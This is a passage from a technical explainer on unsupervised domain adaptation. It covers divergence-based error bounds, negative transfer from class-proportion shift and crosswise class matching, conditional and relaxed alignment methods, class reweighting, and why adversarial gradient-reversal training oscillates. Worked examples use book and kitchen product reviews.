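However, the discriminator minimises a log loss rather than a count of mistakes, and this corresponds to a different distance. Suppose a feature vector z has probability density p_S(z) in the source and p_T(z) in the target. The best possible discriminator gives it a probability of p_S(z)/(p_S(z) + p_T(z)) of coming from the source. Substituting this into the domain loss gives

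L_d = 2 ln 2 − 2 JS(p_S, p_T)

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p_S + p_T)/2:

JS(p_S, p_T) = ½ KL(p_S ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_T ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(p/q) over examples drawn from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. An encoder that raises the domain loss of an ideal discriminator lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

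This also limits the middle term of the bound. By Pinsker's inequality, ½ d_HΔH is at most √(2 JS). Because of the square root, even a small divergence can allow a much larger middle term. For example, if a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 55% of source reviews and 45% of target reviews, the best discriminator's average loss is 0.688 per example, compared with 0.693 for guessing. An engineer seeing these losses might think that the features had hidden the domain completely. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.005, and √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, so the middle term could still add ten percentage points to the bound. A weak discriminator makes this harder to notice, because its higher loss makes the divergence look smaller than it is.

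### Bounds with other distances

Only the second step of the derivation compares the domains. Researchers have replaced that step in several ways, each leading to a different training method.

**Wasserstein distance.** If the source features were a pile of sand and the target features another pile, the Wasserstein distance W₁ would be the average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) gives early guarantees based on this distance. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version under different assumptions:

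e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + 2K W₁(S, T) + η

Here a classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and K limits how fast that number can change as the input changes. The disagreement |h − h′| between two such classifiers can change at most twice as fast, which gives the factor 2K. The proof also assumes that the same input has the same label in both domains.

Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, W₁ depends on how far apart the features are. If every source feature is 0 and every target feature is 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has its maximum value, but W₁ is only 0.01, so with K = 5 the middle term is 0.1. Shen and colleagues replace the discriminator with a critic network that estimates W₁, which also helps stabilise training.

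They argue that K will not be too large in practice because engineers usually regularise a network's weights. This is plausible, but without a value for K there is no numerical guarantee. A small W₁ is also not enough by itself, because an encoder can halve W₁ by halving every feature. The task head then needs twice the slope to make the same predictions, so the product K W₁ stays the same.

On the twelve Amazon pairs, Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82.4% for their method, 80.7% for DANN and 77.8% for source-only training. CORAL, which only matches feature covariances, reached 82.2%. They reported each method's best results from a search over settings, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

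**Margin disparity discrepancy.** The original divergence considers every pair of classifiers, but the proof only needs to compare h with h*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore keep h fixed and vary only the other classifier:

d_h(S, T) = max over h′ in H of [e_T(h, h′) − e_S(h, h′)]

This is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence, so the resulting bound is at least as tight. It is also easier to optimise because training has to find one classifier instead of two.

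They then extend the theory to networks that give each label a score. The *margin* of a prediction is half the difference between the correct label's score and the highest score of any other label. The margin loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls steadily as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin ρ. For example, if the correct label scores 3 and the next highest scores 1, the margin is 1, and the loss is 0.5 when ρ = 2. Replacing errors and disagreements with margin losses gives a bound of the same form, with its own version of η.

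In training, a second label classifier replaces the domain discriminator. It learns to match the task head's predictions on source examples and differ from them on target examples, while a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to prevent this. The loss functions in the theory give poor gradients, so Zhang and colleagues use versions of the log loss instead, with a factor γ = exp(ρ) that controls the margin.

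The guarantee is still far too loose to predict accuracy. One of its finite-sample corrections multiplies the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the scoring functions can fit random labels, by 2k²/ρ. For k = 31 object categories and γ = 4 (where ρ = ln γ), this multiplier is nearly 1,400.

***f*-divergences.** Many measures of difference between distributions have the form

D_φ(S ‖ T) = average over T of φ(p_S/p_T)

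where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(x) = x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(x) = (x − 1)² gives the Pearson χ² divergence. Another choice gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, derived a bound for this whole family in order to connect the theory with the loss that DANN actually uses.

DANN's discriminator does not use the task head's prediction, which is equivalent to assuming that the task head always predicts the same label. Based on their analysis, Acuna and colleagues instead use an auxiliary network with a separate domain score for each label. For example, if the task head predicts that a review is positive, training uses the score for positive reviews.

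They wrongly state that their measure of discrepancy, which contains an absolute value, can never exceed the corresponding *f*-divergence. Wang and Mao (2024) point out in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* that the absolute value invalidates the proof. For example, if the source and target are identical, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0. But with φ(x) = x ln x, comparing a classifier with itself already makes the discrepancy at least 1/e, or about 0.37. Making the *f*-divergence small therefore doesn't ensure that the discrepancy in the bound is small.

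The training method of Acuna and colleagues leaves out the absolute value anyway. Wang and Mao give a bound that does the same. For the Kullback–Leibler case and losses between 0 and 1, it is

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + √(2 D_h) + η

where D_h is a version of the divergence restricted to disagreements between h and other classifiers in H. It is never larger than the full Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(T ‖ S). The square root has the same effect here as before, so D_h must fall below 0.005 to contribute less than 0.1.

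The table gives average accuracies with ResNet-50 as the encoder. Office-Home is a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, including clip art and photographs.

| Method | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| Margin disparity discrepancy | 88.9% | 68.1% |
| *f*-divergence method, Jensen–Shannon | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| *f*-divergence method, Pearson χ² | 89.2% | 68.3% |

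The large gains over DANN seem to have more to do with the task head's predictions than with the choice of distance. DANN and the Jensen–Shannon version of the newer method use the same divergence, yet their accuracies on Office differ by 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 87.6% on Office with γ = 1, so increasing the margin added only 1.3 points. Acuna and colleagues show that that method's practical objective is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence.

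Some of the advantage may also come from differences in training. The papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Acuna and colleagues list identical figures for source-only training and DANN, so these figures probably come from earlier work. On Amazon reviews, Acuna and colleagues report 80.0% for their Jensen–Shannon version and 76.3% for DANN. The DANN figure matches the average in the original DANN paper, but Shen and colleagues got 80.7% with DANN.

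### The term that training leaves out

All these bounds contain some version of η, but the training objectives do not. Leaving η out would be harmless if it were small and fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for sentiment classification on raw word counts. Ben-David and colleagues argue that there is probably a single good classifier for all product types, which gives positive words a positive weight and negative words a negative weight. They treat η as negligible in their experiments.

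DANN changes the features, however, and this changes η. Once the encoder φ is fixed, the only classifiers available are task heads w on top of it, so the relevant quantity is

η_φ = min over w of [e_S(w ∘ φ) + e_T(w ∘ φ)]

In the first section's invented example of conditional shift, "gripping" is a strong sign of a positive book review but not of a positive kitchen review. An encoder that recorded only whether a review contained this word would produce perfectly domain-invariant features, because the word appears in 20% of reviews in each domain. But the best single rule would misclassify 34% of book reviews and 44% of kitchen reviews, so η_φ would be 0.78. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence can be insufficient when no classifier does well on both domains. Acuna and colleagues note that η must be small even if the feature distributions match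 exactly. The pressure to match them can itself increase η.

Newer guarantees can avoid this problem by assuming it does not arise. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a domain discriminator with contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar features to altered versions of the same input. The paper proves that the classifier's excess error falls at a known rate as the number of labelled source examples grows. To extend this result to the target domain, it assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains and the same relation to the labels. Under those assumptions, every task head has the same expected loss in both domains.

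Their rate also requires an enormous amount of unlabelled data. For inputs of 100 numbers, ten features and the lowest smoothness that the result covers, 1,000 labelled examples would require more than 10^56 unlabelled ones. With fewer, the bound still holds, but it has a second term that shrinks extremely slowly as unlabelled data is added, so it guarantees little about a real dataset.

Measuring η directly requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels to estimate η accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Wang and Mao show that the error of one domain's ideal labelling rule on the other domain can replace η, but calculating this error also requires labels from both domains. During training, an engineer can monitor the source error and the discriminator's loss, but both may appear to improve while η_φ rises. Ha and Chen (2025)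 point out in *When few labeled target data suffice* that there is no straightforward way to detect such a failure without labelled target data.

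## When does making features domain-invariant increase error?

A classifier can do worse on the target domain than one trained only on source data, even when its encoder produces perfectly domain-invariant features that allow perfect source predictions. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. One cause is a difference in class proportions between the domains, which forces such a classifier to misclassify some target examples. Even when the proportions are equal, the encoder can give positive reviews in one domain the same features as negative reviews in the other, and the training losses don't reveal the error.

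### Different class proportions force errors

Suppose that 50% of book reviews and 90% of kitchen reviews are positive. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any task head labels the same share of reviews positive in both. Call this share q. The task head must misclassify at least |q − 0.5| of the book reviews, because its share of positive predictions is off by that much, and at least |q − 0.9| of the kitchen reviews. Therefore

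e_S + e_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

Any q between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same minimum total, but q affects how the errors are split between the domains. Training uses labels only from book reviews, so it pushes q towards 0.5, and the errors fall on the kitchen reviews. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) formally state that with perfect invariance and no source errors, the target error is at least the difference between the two domains' shares of positive examples. Here the network could classify at most 60% of kitchen reviews correctly, although always answering "positive" would be correct for 90%.

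The forced errors are all positive kitchen reviews. Negative book reviews take up half of the feature distribution, so half of the kitchen reviews must fall there too. Only 10% of kitchen reviews are negative, so another 40% that are positive must fall in that half as well.

Wu and colleagues tested DANN on synthetic data with these same proportions. Each domain had two clusters of points, one per label, and clusters with the same label overlapped slightly between the domains. Source-only training classified 89.4% of the target correctly, while DANN classified 59.1% correctly, just under the 60% limit. When the target was balanced as well, DANN's accuracy was above 99%, so the change in proportions alone caused the drop.

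### A lower bound for imperfect invariance

Real features are never perfectly invariant. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that allows for the difference that remains:

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

Here Y_S and Y_T are the true labels in each domain, Z_S and Z_T are the features, and d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. Zhao and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so the divergence is at most 1 instead of ln 2. The proof has four steps, in which Ŷ_S and Ŷ_T are the predicted labels.

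1. The distance d obeys the triangle inequality, so d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
2. The task head computes its predictions from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. So d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T).
3. A classifier with error e predicts each label about as often as it occurs, and the distance between predicted and true proportions is at most √e.
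4. Combining these gives √e_S + √e_T ≥ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T). The result follows by squaring both sides, because (√a + √b)² is never more than 2(a + b).

For shares of 50% and 90%, the divergence between the labels is 0.147, so under perfect invariance this bound guarantees only that the total error is at least 0.073, compared with 0.4 from the counting argument. The counting argument also extends to imperfect invariance. If the total variation between the features is t, the shares of positive predictions can differ by at most t, so the errors sum to at least 0.4 − t.

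The Jensen–Shannon version is useful mainly because DANN's discriminator estimates this same divergence. By the second step, if a network makes no errors in either domain, the divergence between the two domains' features must be at least 0.147. An ideal discriminator would then have an average loss of at most 0.59 per example, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the encoder pushes that loss above 0.59, the network must make errors in at least one domain. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same bound holds when each domain has its own encoder, as in ADDA.

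Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences between the datasets in how common each digit is. This is consistent with their theory, but the digit proportions are not very different, so the bound accounts for only a small error.

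### Classes matched crosswise

The other example in the same paper does not depend on class proportions. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are labeled positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are labeled positive. A rule that predicts "positive" between −½ and 1½ is correct for every input in both domains.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so they are invariant. But the positive examples are in the upper half of this range for the source and the lower half for the target. Any prediction the task head makes for a given feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so e_S + e_T = 1. A task head with no source errors therefore gets every target example wrong. The ideal joint error η rises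 from 0 for the raw inputs to 1 for these features.

A different encoder would have solved the problem. It would map each target input x to 2 − x and still add 1 to source inputs. The features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the positive examples would be in the upper half in both domains. DANN's task loss and domain loss are the same for both encoders, so the losses alone are no basis for choosing the better one. The lower bound doesn't help either. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is zero here because both domains are half positive.

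Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a two-variable example of the same failure, which is easy to restate in terms of reviews. Suppose reviews differ only in tone and length, and the correct label depends only on tone. Happy readers write long book reviews and disappointed readers write short ones, while customers reviewing kitchen products write long reviews only when they have a complaint.

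| Kind of review | Label | Share of book reviews | Share of kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased, long | Positive | 50% | 0% |
| Pleased, short | Positive | 0% | 50% |
| Displeased, long | Negative | 0% | 50% |
| Displeased, short | Negative | 50% | 0% |

An encoder that records only tone gives invariant features, because half the reviews in each domain have a pleased tone, and a classifier trained on these features labels every review correctly. An encoder that records only length also gives invariant features, because half the reviews in each domain are long. The task head learns from the book reviews that long means positive, so it labels every book review correctly and every kitchen review incorrectly.

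The inputs in this example satisfy covariate shift because a review with a given tone and length has the same label in both domains. The length features don't satisfy it, because a long review is positive in one domain and negative in the other. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift in the inputs doesn't generally carry over to the features unless the encoder is *invertible*, meaning that the features determine the input exactly. An encoder that discards information can create a conditional shift that wasn't in the data.

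### Missing overlap and lost information

None of the kinds of kitchen review in the table appear among the book reviews. A domain's *support* is the set of inputs that can occur in it, and here the two supports don't overlap. If the source support covered the target support and covariate shift held, an engineer with enough book reviews could use the weights p_T(x)/p_S(x) from the first section to learn the right label for every kind of kitchen review. Invariance would then be unnecessary, and it would be harmful if the two domains had different class proportions.

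The distance between two domains can be a misleading measure of how hard adaptation is. Johansson and colleagues construct one pair of domains in which the source fully covers the target and another in which it covers only part of the target. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger for the first pair, so a method that penalises it would give the solvable problem the larger penalty.

They propose a bound that measures coverage instead. For the share of examples misclassified, it has the form

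target error ≤ reweighted source error + uncovered target share + information loss

The first term weights each source example by p_T(z)/p_S(z) if the source density of its features z is at least a threshold ε, and by 1 otherwise. The second term is the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the source's in regions where the source density is below ε. The third term is the extra target error when the same feature vector has different label probabilities in the two domains.

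An engineer can estimate the first two terms from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but the third requires target labels. In the review example, the length encoder scores 0 on the first two terms and 1 on the third. An invertible encoder would make the third term zero, but it can't improve the coverage. To improve coverage, an encoder has to discard some of what distinguishes the domains, and the engineer has no direct way to check that it discarded the right things. Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a loss for failing to reconstruct the input from the features, which at least limits how much the encoder discards.

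One experiment tested DANN with MNIST as the source and removed one digit after another from the target. When the target was also MNIST, the source covered it completely, so no adaptation was needed, yet DANN's error rose steadily as more digits were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped while few digits were missing, but after more were removed it did no better than source-only training.

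Johansson and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained new task heads on target labels. These were almost as accurate as networks trained on target labels from the start, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits. In this experiment, at least, the error seems to have come from mismatched classes, with the original task heads applying the rule learned on the source to features that corresponded to different digits in the target.

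DANN can help even when the two domains' inputs don't overlap. The colour images in MNIST-M never occur in MNIST, but DANN still helped a great deal when all ten digits were present. The encoder can create overlap in the features, as long as it brings together the right classes.

### Using predictions to match the right classes

If the target labels were known, an engineer could train the encoder to match positive kitchen reviews with positive book reviews, and negative with negative. Several methods do this with predicted labels. *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2018) introduced MADA, which has a separate domain discriminator for each class. Each discriminator receives the features multiplied by the predicted probability of its class. If the task head gives a kitchen review an 80% probability of being positive, the "positive" discriminator receives 0.8 times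 its feature vector and the "negative" one receives 0.2 times. The reversed gradients then mostly move the review's features toward those of positive book reviews.

On the six pairs of Office domains, with ResNet as the encoder, MADA averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for ordinary gradient reversal. The gain was smaller when the discriminators shared weights, which suggests that separating them by class matters. In another test, with AlexNet as the encoder, Pei and colleagues removed 6 of the 31 object categories from the target. Gradient reversal scored 66.6%, below the 68.4% of source-only training, while MADA reached 73.7%.

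*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) achieves something similar with one discriminator. Its method, CDAN, gives the discriminator the product of every feature with every class probability. For features (2, 1) and probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the discriminator receives (1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2). These products are more informative than a vector that lists the features and probabilities side by side. When the predictions are certain and correct, the average of the products keeps the features of each class separate, while the average of the side-by-side vector mixes the classes together. With 256 features and 31 classes, there would be 7,936 products. When the number exceeds 4,096, CDAN multiplies random projections of the features and predictions instead.

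In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared CDAN and DANN on MNIST and USPS digits, where CDAN averaged 95.7% accuracy and DANN 93.2%. They then made the source unbalanced by keeping only 30% of the examples from half of its classes. CDAN fell to 88.2% and DANN to 83.2%, although both still beat source-only training at 75.7%.

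CDAN therefore reduces the harm but doesn't remove its cause. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues also applies to CDAN, and extend it to any number of classes. If CDAN's products of features and predictions have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. When 50% of reviews are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the two domains' error rates therefore still add up to at least 0.4.

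Neither MADA nor CDAN rules out crosswise matching. The predictions are a function of the features, so when the features have identical distributions in both domains, the products of features and predictions do too. The length encoder in the review example therefore makes the domains indistinguishable to the discriminators of MADA and CDAN, just as it does to DANN's. These methods can help by changing how training proceeds. A target example that already looks somewhat positive moves towards the positive source examples. This depends on the task head classifying most target examples correctly before alignment begins.

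### Using disagreement between classifiers

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) drops the domain discriminator. Saito and colleagues argue that the discriminator ignores the boundaries between classes, so the encoder may place target examples near a boundary, where their class is ambiguous. Their method, MCD, trains two task heads on the same features and uses differences between the heads' predictions to find target examples unlike any in the source.

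*Discriminative Feature Alignment* (2020) describes the training as a cycle of three steps:

1. Train the encoder and both task heads to classify the source correctly.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and train the task heads to disagree as much as possible on the target while still classifying the source correctly.
3. Keep the task heads fixed and train the encoder to make them agree on the target.

*Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) measures disagreement as the average difference between the probabilities that the two heads give to each class. If one head gives a kitchen review a 90% probability of being positive and the other gives it 40%, the disagreement is 0.5. Two heads that are both accurate on book reviews can't disagree much about features typical of book reviews. The encoder can therefore reduce disagreement on kitchen reviews by moving their features closer to those typical of book reviews.

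MCD doesn't require equal distributions, so a difference in class proportions doesn't force errors. *Discriminative Feature Alignment* credits it with state-of-the-art results on digits and traffic signs. However, MCD assumes that target examples start out closer to source examples of their own class than to those of another class. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that MCD is unlikely to work when the domain shift is very large, because the best target classifier may not be among those that do well on the source.

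The two heads can also agree on a wrong answer. In the review example, one head could rely on tone and the other on length. Both would classify every book review correctly but disagree about every kitchen review. The encoder could end the disagreement by discarding length, which would make both heads right about the kitchen reviews, or by discarding tone, which would make both wrong about them.

### Requiring coverage instead of equality

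Wu and colleagues keep the adversarial approach but ask for less. Their condition limits how much more common any feature vector z may be in the target than in the source:

p_T(z)/p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

With β = 0, this condition requires identical distributions. A larger β still requires the source features to cover the target features, but allows their proportions to differ. In the example with 50% and 90% positive reviews, for a classifier to separate the classes perfectly, positive features must be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source, so β must be at least 0.8. Negative features are only a fifth as common in the target, which the condition allows because it sets no lower limit on the ratio.

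One way to train for this condition is to sort the source examples in each batch by how closely they resemble target examples, according to the discriminator, and use only the top 1/(1 + β) in the domain loss. With β = 4, this is a fifth of the source examples, so the encoder no longer has to match target examples to the rest. Wu and colleagues also derived relaxed versions of the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances.

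On their synthetic data, all five versions they tried reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4, compared with 59.1% for DANN. With β = 0.5, which is too small in theory, accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 99.9%. The table shows their results on handwritten digits for the sorting method with β = 4. The source always contained all ten digits in equal numbers.

| Source → target | Digits in target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 |
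|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |

With half the digits missing, DANN did worse than source-only training in three of the four cases. The relaxed method beat source-only training in all six settings, but its accuracy depends on β. In theory β = 1 is enough when half the digits are missing, yet it gave only 49.1% accuracy on digits 5–9 from MNIST to USPS, which is worse than no adaptation. Without target labels, the right β would be hard to choose.

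Relaxing the condition doesn't prevent crosswise matching, because an encoder that pairs the wrong classes can also satisfy the relaxed condition. Wu and colleagues therefore also assume that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label, and that every cluster overlaps the source. A continuous encoder can't split a connected cluster across two regions with a gap between them, so if the source classes are well separated, every cluster ends up with the class of the source examples it contains. In their example, the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target has medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized cats connect the large cats to the small ones.

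For reviews, this would mean that any kitchen review can be linked to a book review by a chain of gradually changing reviews with the same label. The condition doesn't hold in the tone-and-length example, where the two domains have no reviews in common. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover completely disjoint domains, although adaptation sometimes works there in practice.

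### Reweighting the classes

Another repair estimates the target's class proportions and corrects for them before comparing the domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues base it on an assumption that they call *generalised label shift*:

p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every label y

The generalised assumption is that positive reviews have the same feature distribution in both domains, and so do negative reviews, but the proportions of positive and negative reviews may differ. Ordinary label shift makes the same assumption about the raw inputs, which is implausible for reviews of books and kitchen products. Under the generalised assumption, the sum of the source and target errors, e_S + e_T, is at most twice the source error on the worst-classified label. If the task head misclassifies 5% of positive book reviews and 10% of negative ones, e_S + e_T ≤ 0.2. This is consistent with the lower bound,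 because the features as a whole no longer have to be invariant.

Each source example with label y gets the weight w_y = p_T(y)/p_S(y) in the domain loss. If 50% of book reviews and 90% of kitchen reviews are positive, each positive book review counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each negative one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The weighted book reviews are then 90% positive, like the kitchen reviews, so the encoder can match the two domains without misclassifying any review.

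The target proportions are unknown, but the classifier's errors on the source help to estimate them. Suppose it recognises 90% of positive book reviews and 80% of negative ones, and labels 83% of kitchen reviews positive. If it makes mistakes at the same rates in both domains, the weights must satisfy

0.45 w₊ + 0.10 w₋ = 0.83
0.05 w₊ + 0.40 w₋ = 0.17

The coefficients are shares of all book reviews. For example, 45% are positive reviews that the classifier labels correctly, and 10% are negative reviews that it labels positive. Solving the equations gives w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2, the correct weights. Using the predicted share directly would have given 0.83/0.5 = 1.66 for positive reviews. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead fit the weights by least squares, because solving the equations exactly is unstable with noisy data. They update the weights after every pass through the training data.

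They generated 100 tasks by removing various digits from MNIST or USPS, and adding the weights to DANN improved accuracy on all of them, by an average of 6.6 points. The gains tended to be larger when the label proportions differed more. On standard datasets with fairly balanced classes, the average gains were only 1.2 to 2.7 points. On Office-Home with an unbalanced source, DANN scored 51.8%, barely above the 51.3% from source-only training. The estimated weights raised DANN's score to 57.6%, and the true weights raised it to 60.9%.

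An ablation on the unbalanced digits supports the explanation based on class proportions. Using the true weights in the domain loss alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while balancing the classes in the task loss alone raised it to only 84.5%. These figures are the best target accuracies reached during training, which probably favours DANN because its accuracy on these digits peaked early and then fell.

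Matching the weighted distributions still doesn't guarantee that the right classes match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it does if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and that region is the same in both domains. This assumption rules out matching a class in one domain to a different class in the other, but checking it requires target labels.

### How predicted labels reinforce mistakes

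Suppose a task head trained on book reviews gives the positive review "I use it every single day" only a 30% probability of being positive. MADA multiplies the review's features by 0.7 before passing them to the "negative" discriminator, whose reversed gradient makes them more like those of negative book reviews. The probability might then fall to 20%, which would raise the weight on this wrong match to 0.8. The same process helps when the first prediction is right, so MADA tends to reinforce the classifier's initial predictions on the target domain.

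CDAN is vulnerable for the same reason. Long and colleagues warn that conditioning the discriminator on uncertain predictions is risky, and one version of their method gives more weight to examples with confident predictions. This reduces the influence of borderline cases, but not of confident mistakes, which domain shift can easily produce. For example, a classifier may be very confident that a review calling a pair of tongs "gripping" is positive, whether or not the reviewer liked them.

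Wrong class weights can also produce a classifier whose predictions make those weights appear correct. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier reweighting methods for a "cyclic dependency", because those methods need a good classifier to find the weights that are supposed to produce one. Estimating the weights from the classifier's source errors is more careful, but it assumes that those errors occur at the same rates in the target. Suppose that 90% of kitchen reviews are positive, and that DANN has matched the features perfectly without weights and makes no source errors. It then labels only 50% of the kitchen reviews positive. The equations become 0.5 w₊ = 0.5 and 0.5 w₋ = 0.5, so both weights equal 1, which wrongly implies that the class proportions are the same in both domains.

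Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that their estimate of the weights is stable once training has converged, but not that it converges to the true weights. In their experiment on unbalanced digits, the estimated weights moved steadily closer to the true ones without reaching them. Updating the weights from early in training probably helps, because training hasn't yet forced the features into the wrong proportions.

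### What no method can do without labels or assumptions

In the tone-and-length example, the rules "pleased means positive" and "long means positive" both fit every book review but give opposite answers for every kitchen review. A classifier that labels 70% of kitchen reviews correctly under one rule therefore labels only 30% correctly under the other. Any training method will do no better than guessing under at least one of the rules, and more unlabelled kitchen reviews would not change this. Johansson and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the engineer knows that some domain-invariant encoder would work perfectly in both domains. Here, that knowledge doesn't identify the correct rule, because each rule has such an encoder.

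People can easily choose between the rules because they know that tone matters to sentiment and length doesn't. This knowledge is an assumption about how the domains relate, and it doesn't come from the data.

Ha and Chen consider what unlabelled target data can add to such assumptions. If the inputs cause the label, you can't tell from the distribution of the inputs alone how the label depends on them. But if the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in that process can be detectable in the unlabelled data. Sentiment probably fits the second case, since customers form an opinion before they write about it.

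A few target labels can help a great deal, but only with an assumption about how the domains are related. If the engineer knows that one of the two rules is correct, a single labelled kitchen review is enough to show which. Without any such assumption, a small number of target labels isn't generally enough, even with unlimited source data and unlabelled target data. Ha and Chen prove for linear models that when the domains differ in only a few respects, the number of target labels needed grows with the number of differences rather than the number of features.

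## Why is the adversarial game hard to train, and what stabilises it?

The failures in the previous section can happen even when training finds an exact solution to DANN's objective, and often it doesn't find one. Gradient descent with a reversal layer can fail to reach a solution, although Ganin and colleagues wrote that it "converges to a saddle point". When two parts of a network have opposed objectives, each part's steps change the problem the other is solving. The weights can then circle the solution or move steadily away from it.

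### Why simultaneous steps go in circles

The simplest example is a game with two numbers, in which x changes to make the product xy smaller and y changes to make it larger. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use it to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) are hard to train. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size μ, the simultaneous gradient steps are

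x ← x − μy
y ← y + μx

From (1, 0) with μ = 0.1, the first two steps lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). Every step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, so the point moves round the solution and slightly away from it. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + μ². One trip round takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the solution by 37%. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown 145-fold. A smaller μ slows this growth but does not stop it.

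If x moves first and y then responds to the new x, the updates are *alternating*. The quantity x² + y² − μxy then stays constant, so the point keeps circling the origin without converging or escaping. Gidel and colleagues also analyse *extrapolation*, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original point. This multiplies x² + y² by 1 − μ² + μ⁴ at each step, so after 1,000 steps the distance from the origin is 0.7% of what it was. Each update requires a second gradient computation.

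The toy game is an extreme case because nothing in it pulls the weights towards the solution. In a DANN, the task loss supplies some of this pull. Suppose that near a solution the weights approach it at rate s and rotate around it at rate r. One simultaneous step of size μ then multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 − μs)² + (μr)². The distance shrinks only if μ < 2s/(s² + r²), so the steps must be very small when the rotation is strong and the pull is weak.

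Alternating updates tolerate rotation much better than simultaneous ones do. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which each side's loss curves towards a single best response. Let κ be the largest curvature or coupling divided by the smallest curvature. Close to the solution, each simultaneous step is guaranteed to multiply the remaining distance by at most about 1 − 1/(4κ²), and each alternating step by at most about 1 − 1/(2κ). If κ = 100, reducing the distance tenfold takes at most about 92,000 simultaneous steps or 460 alternating ones. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions, so these numbers can't predict training times, but alternating updates also sped up GAN training considerably in the paper's experiments. Training with a gradient reversal layer needs only a single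 pass because it updates everything simultaneously.

### Better solvers

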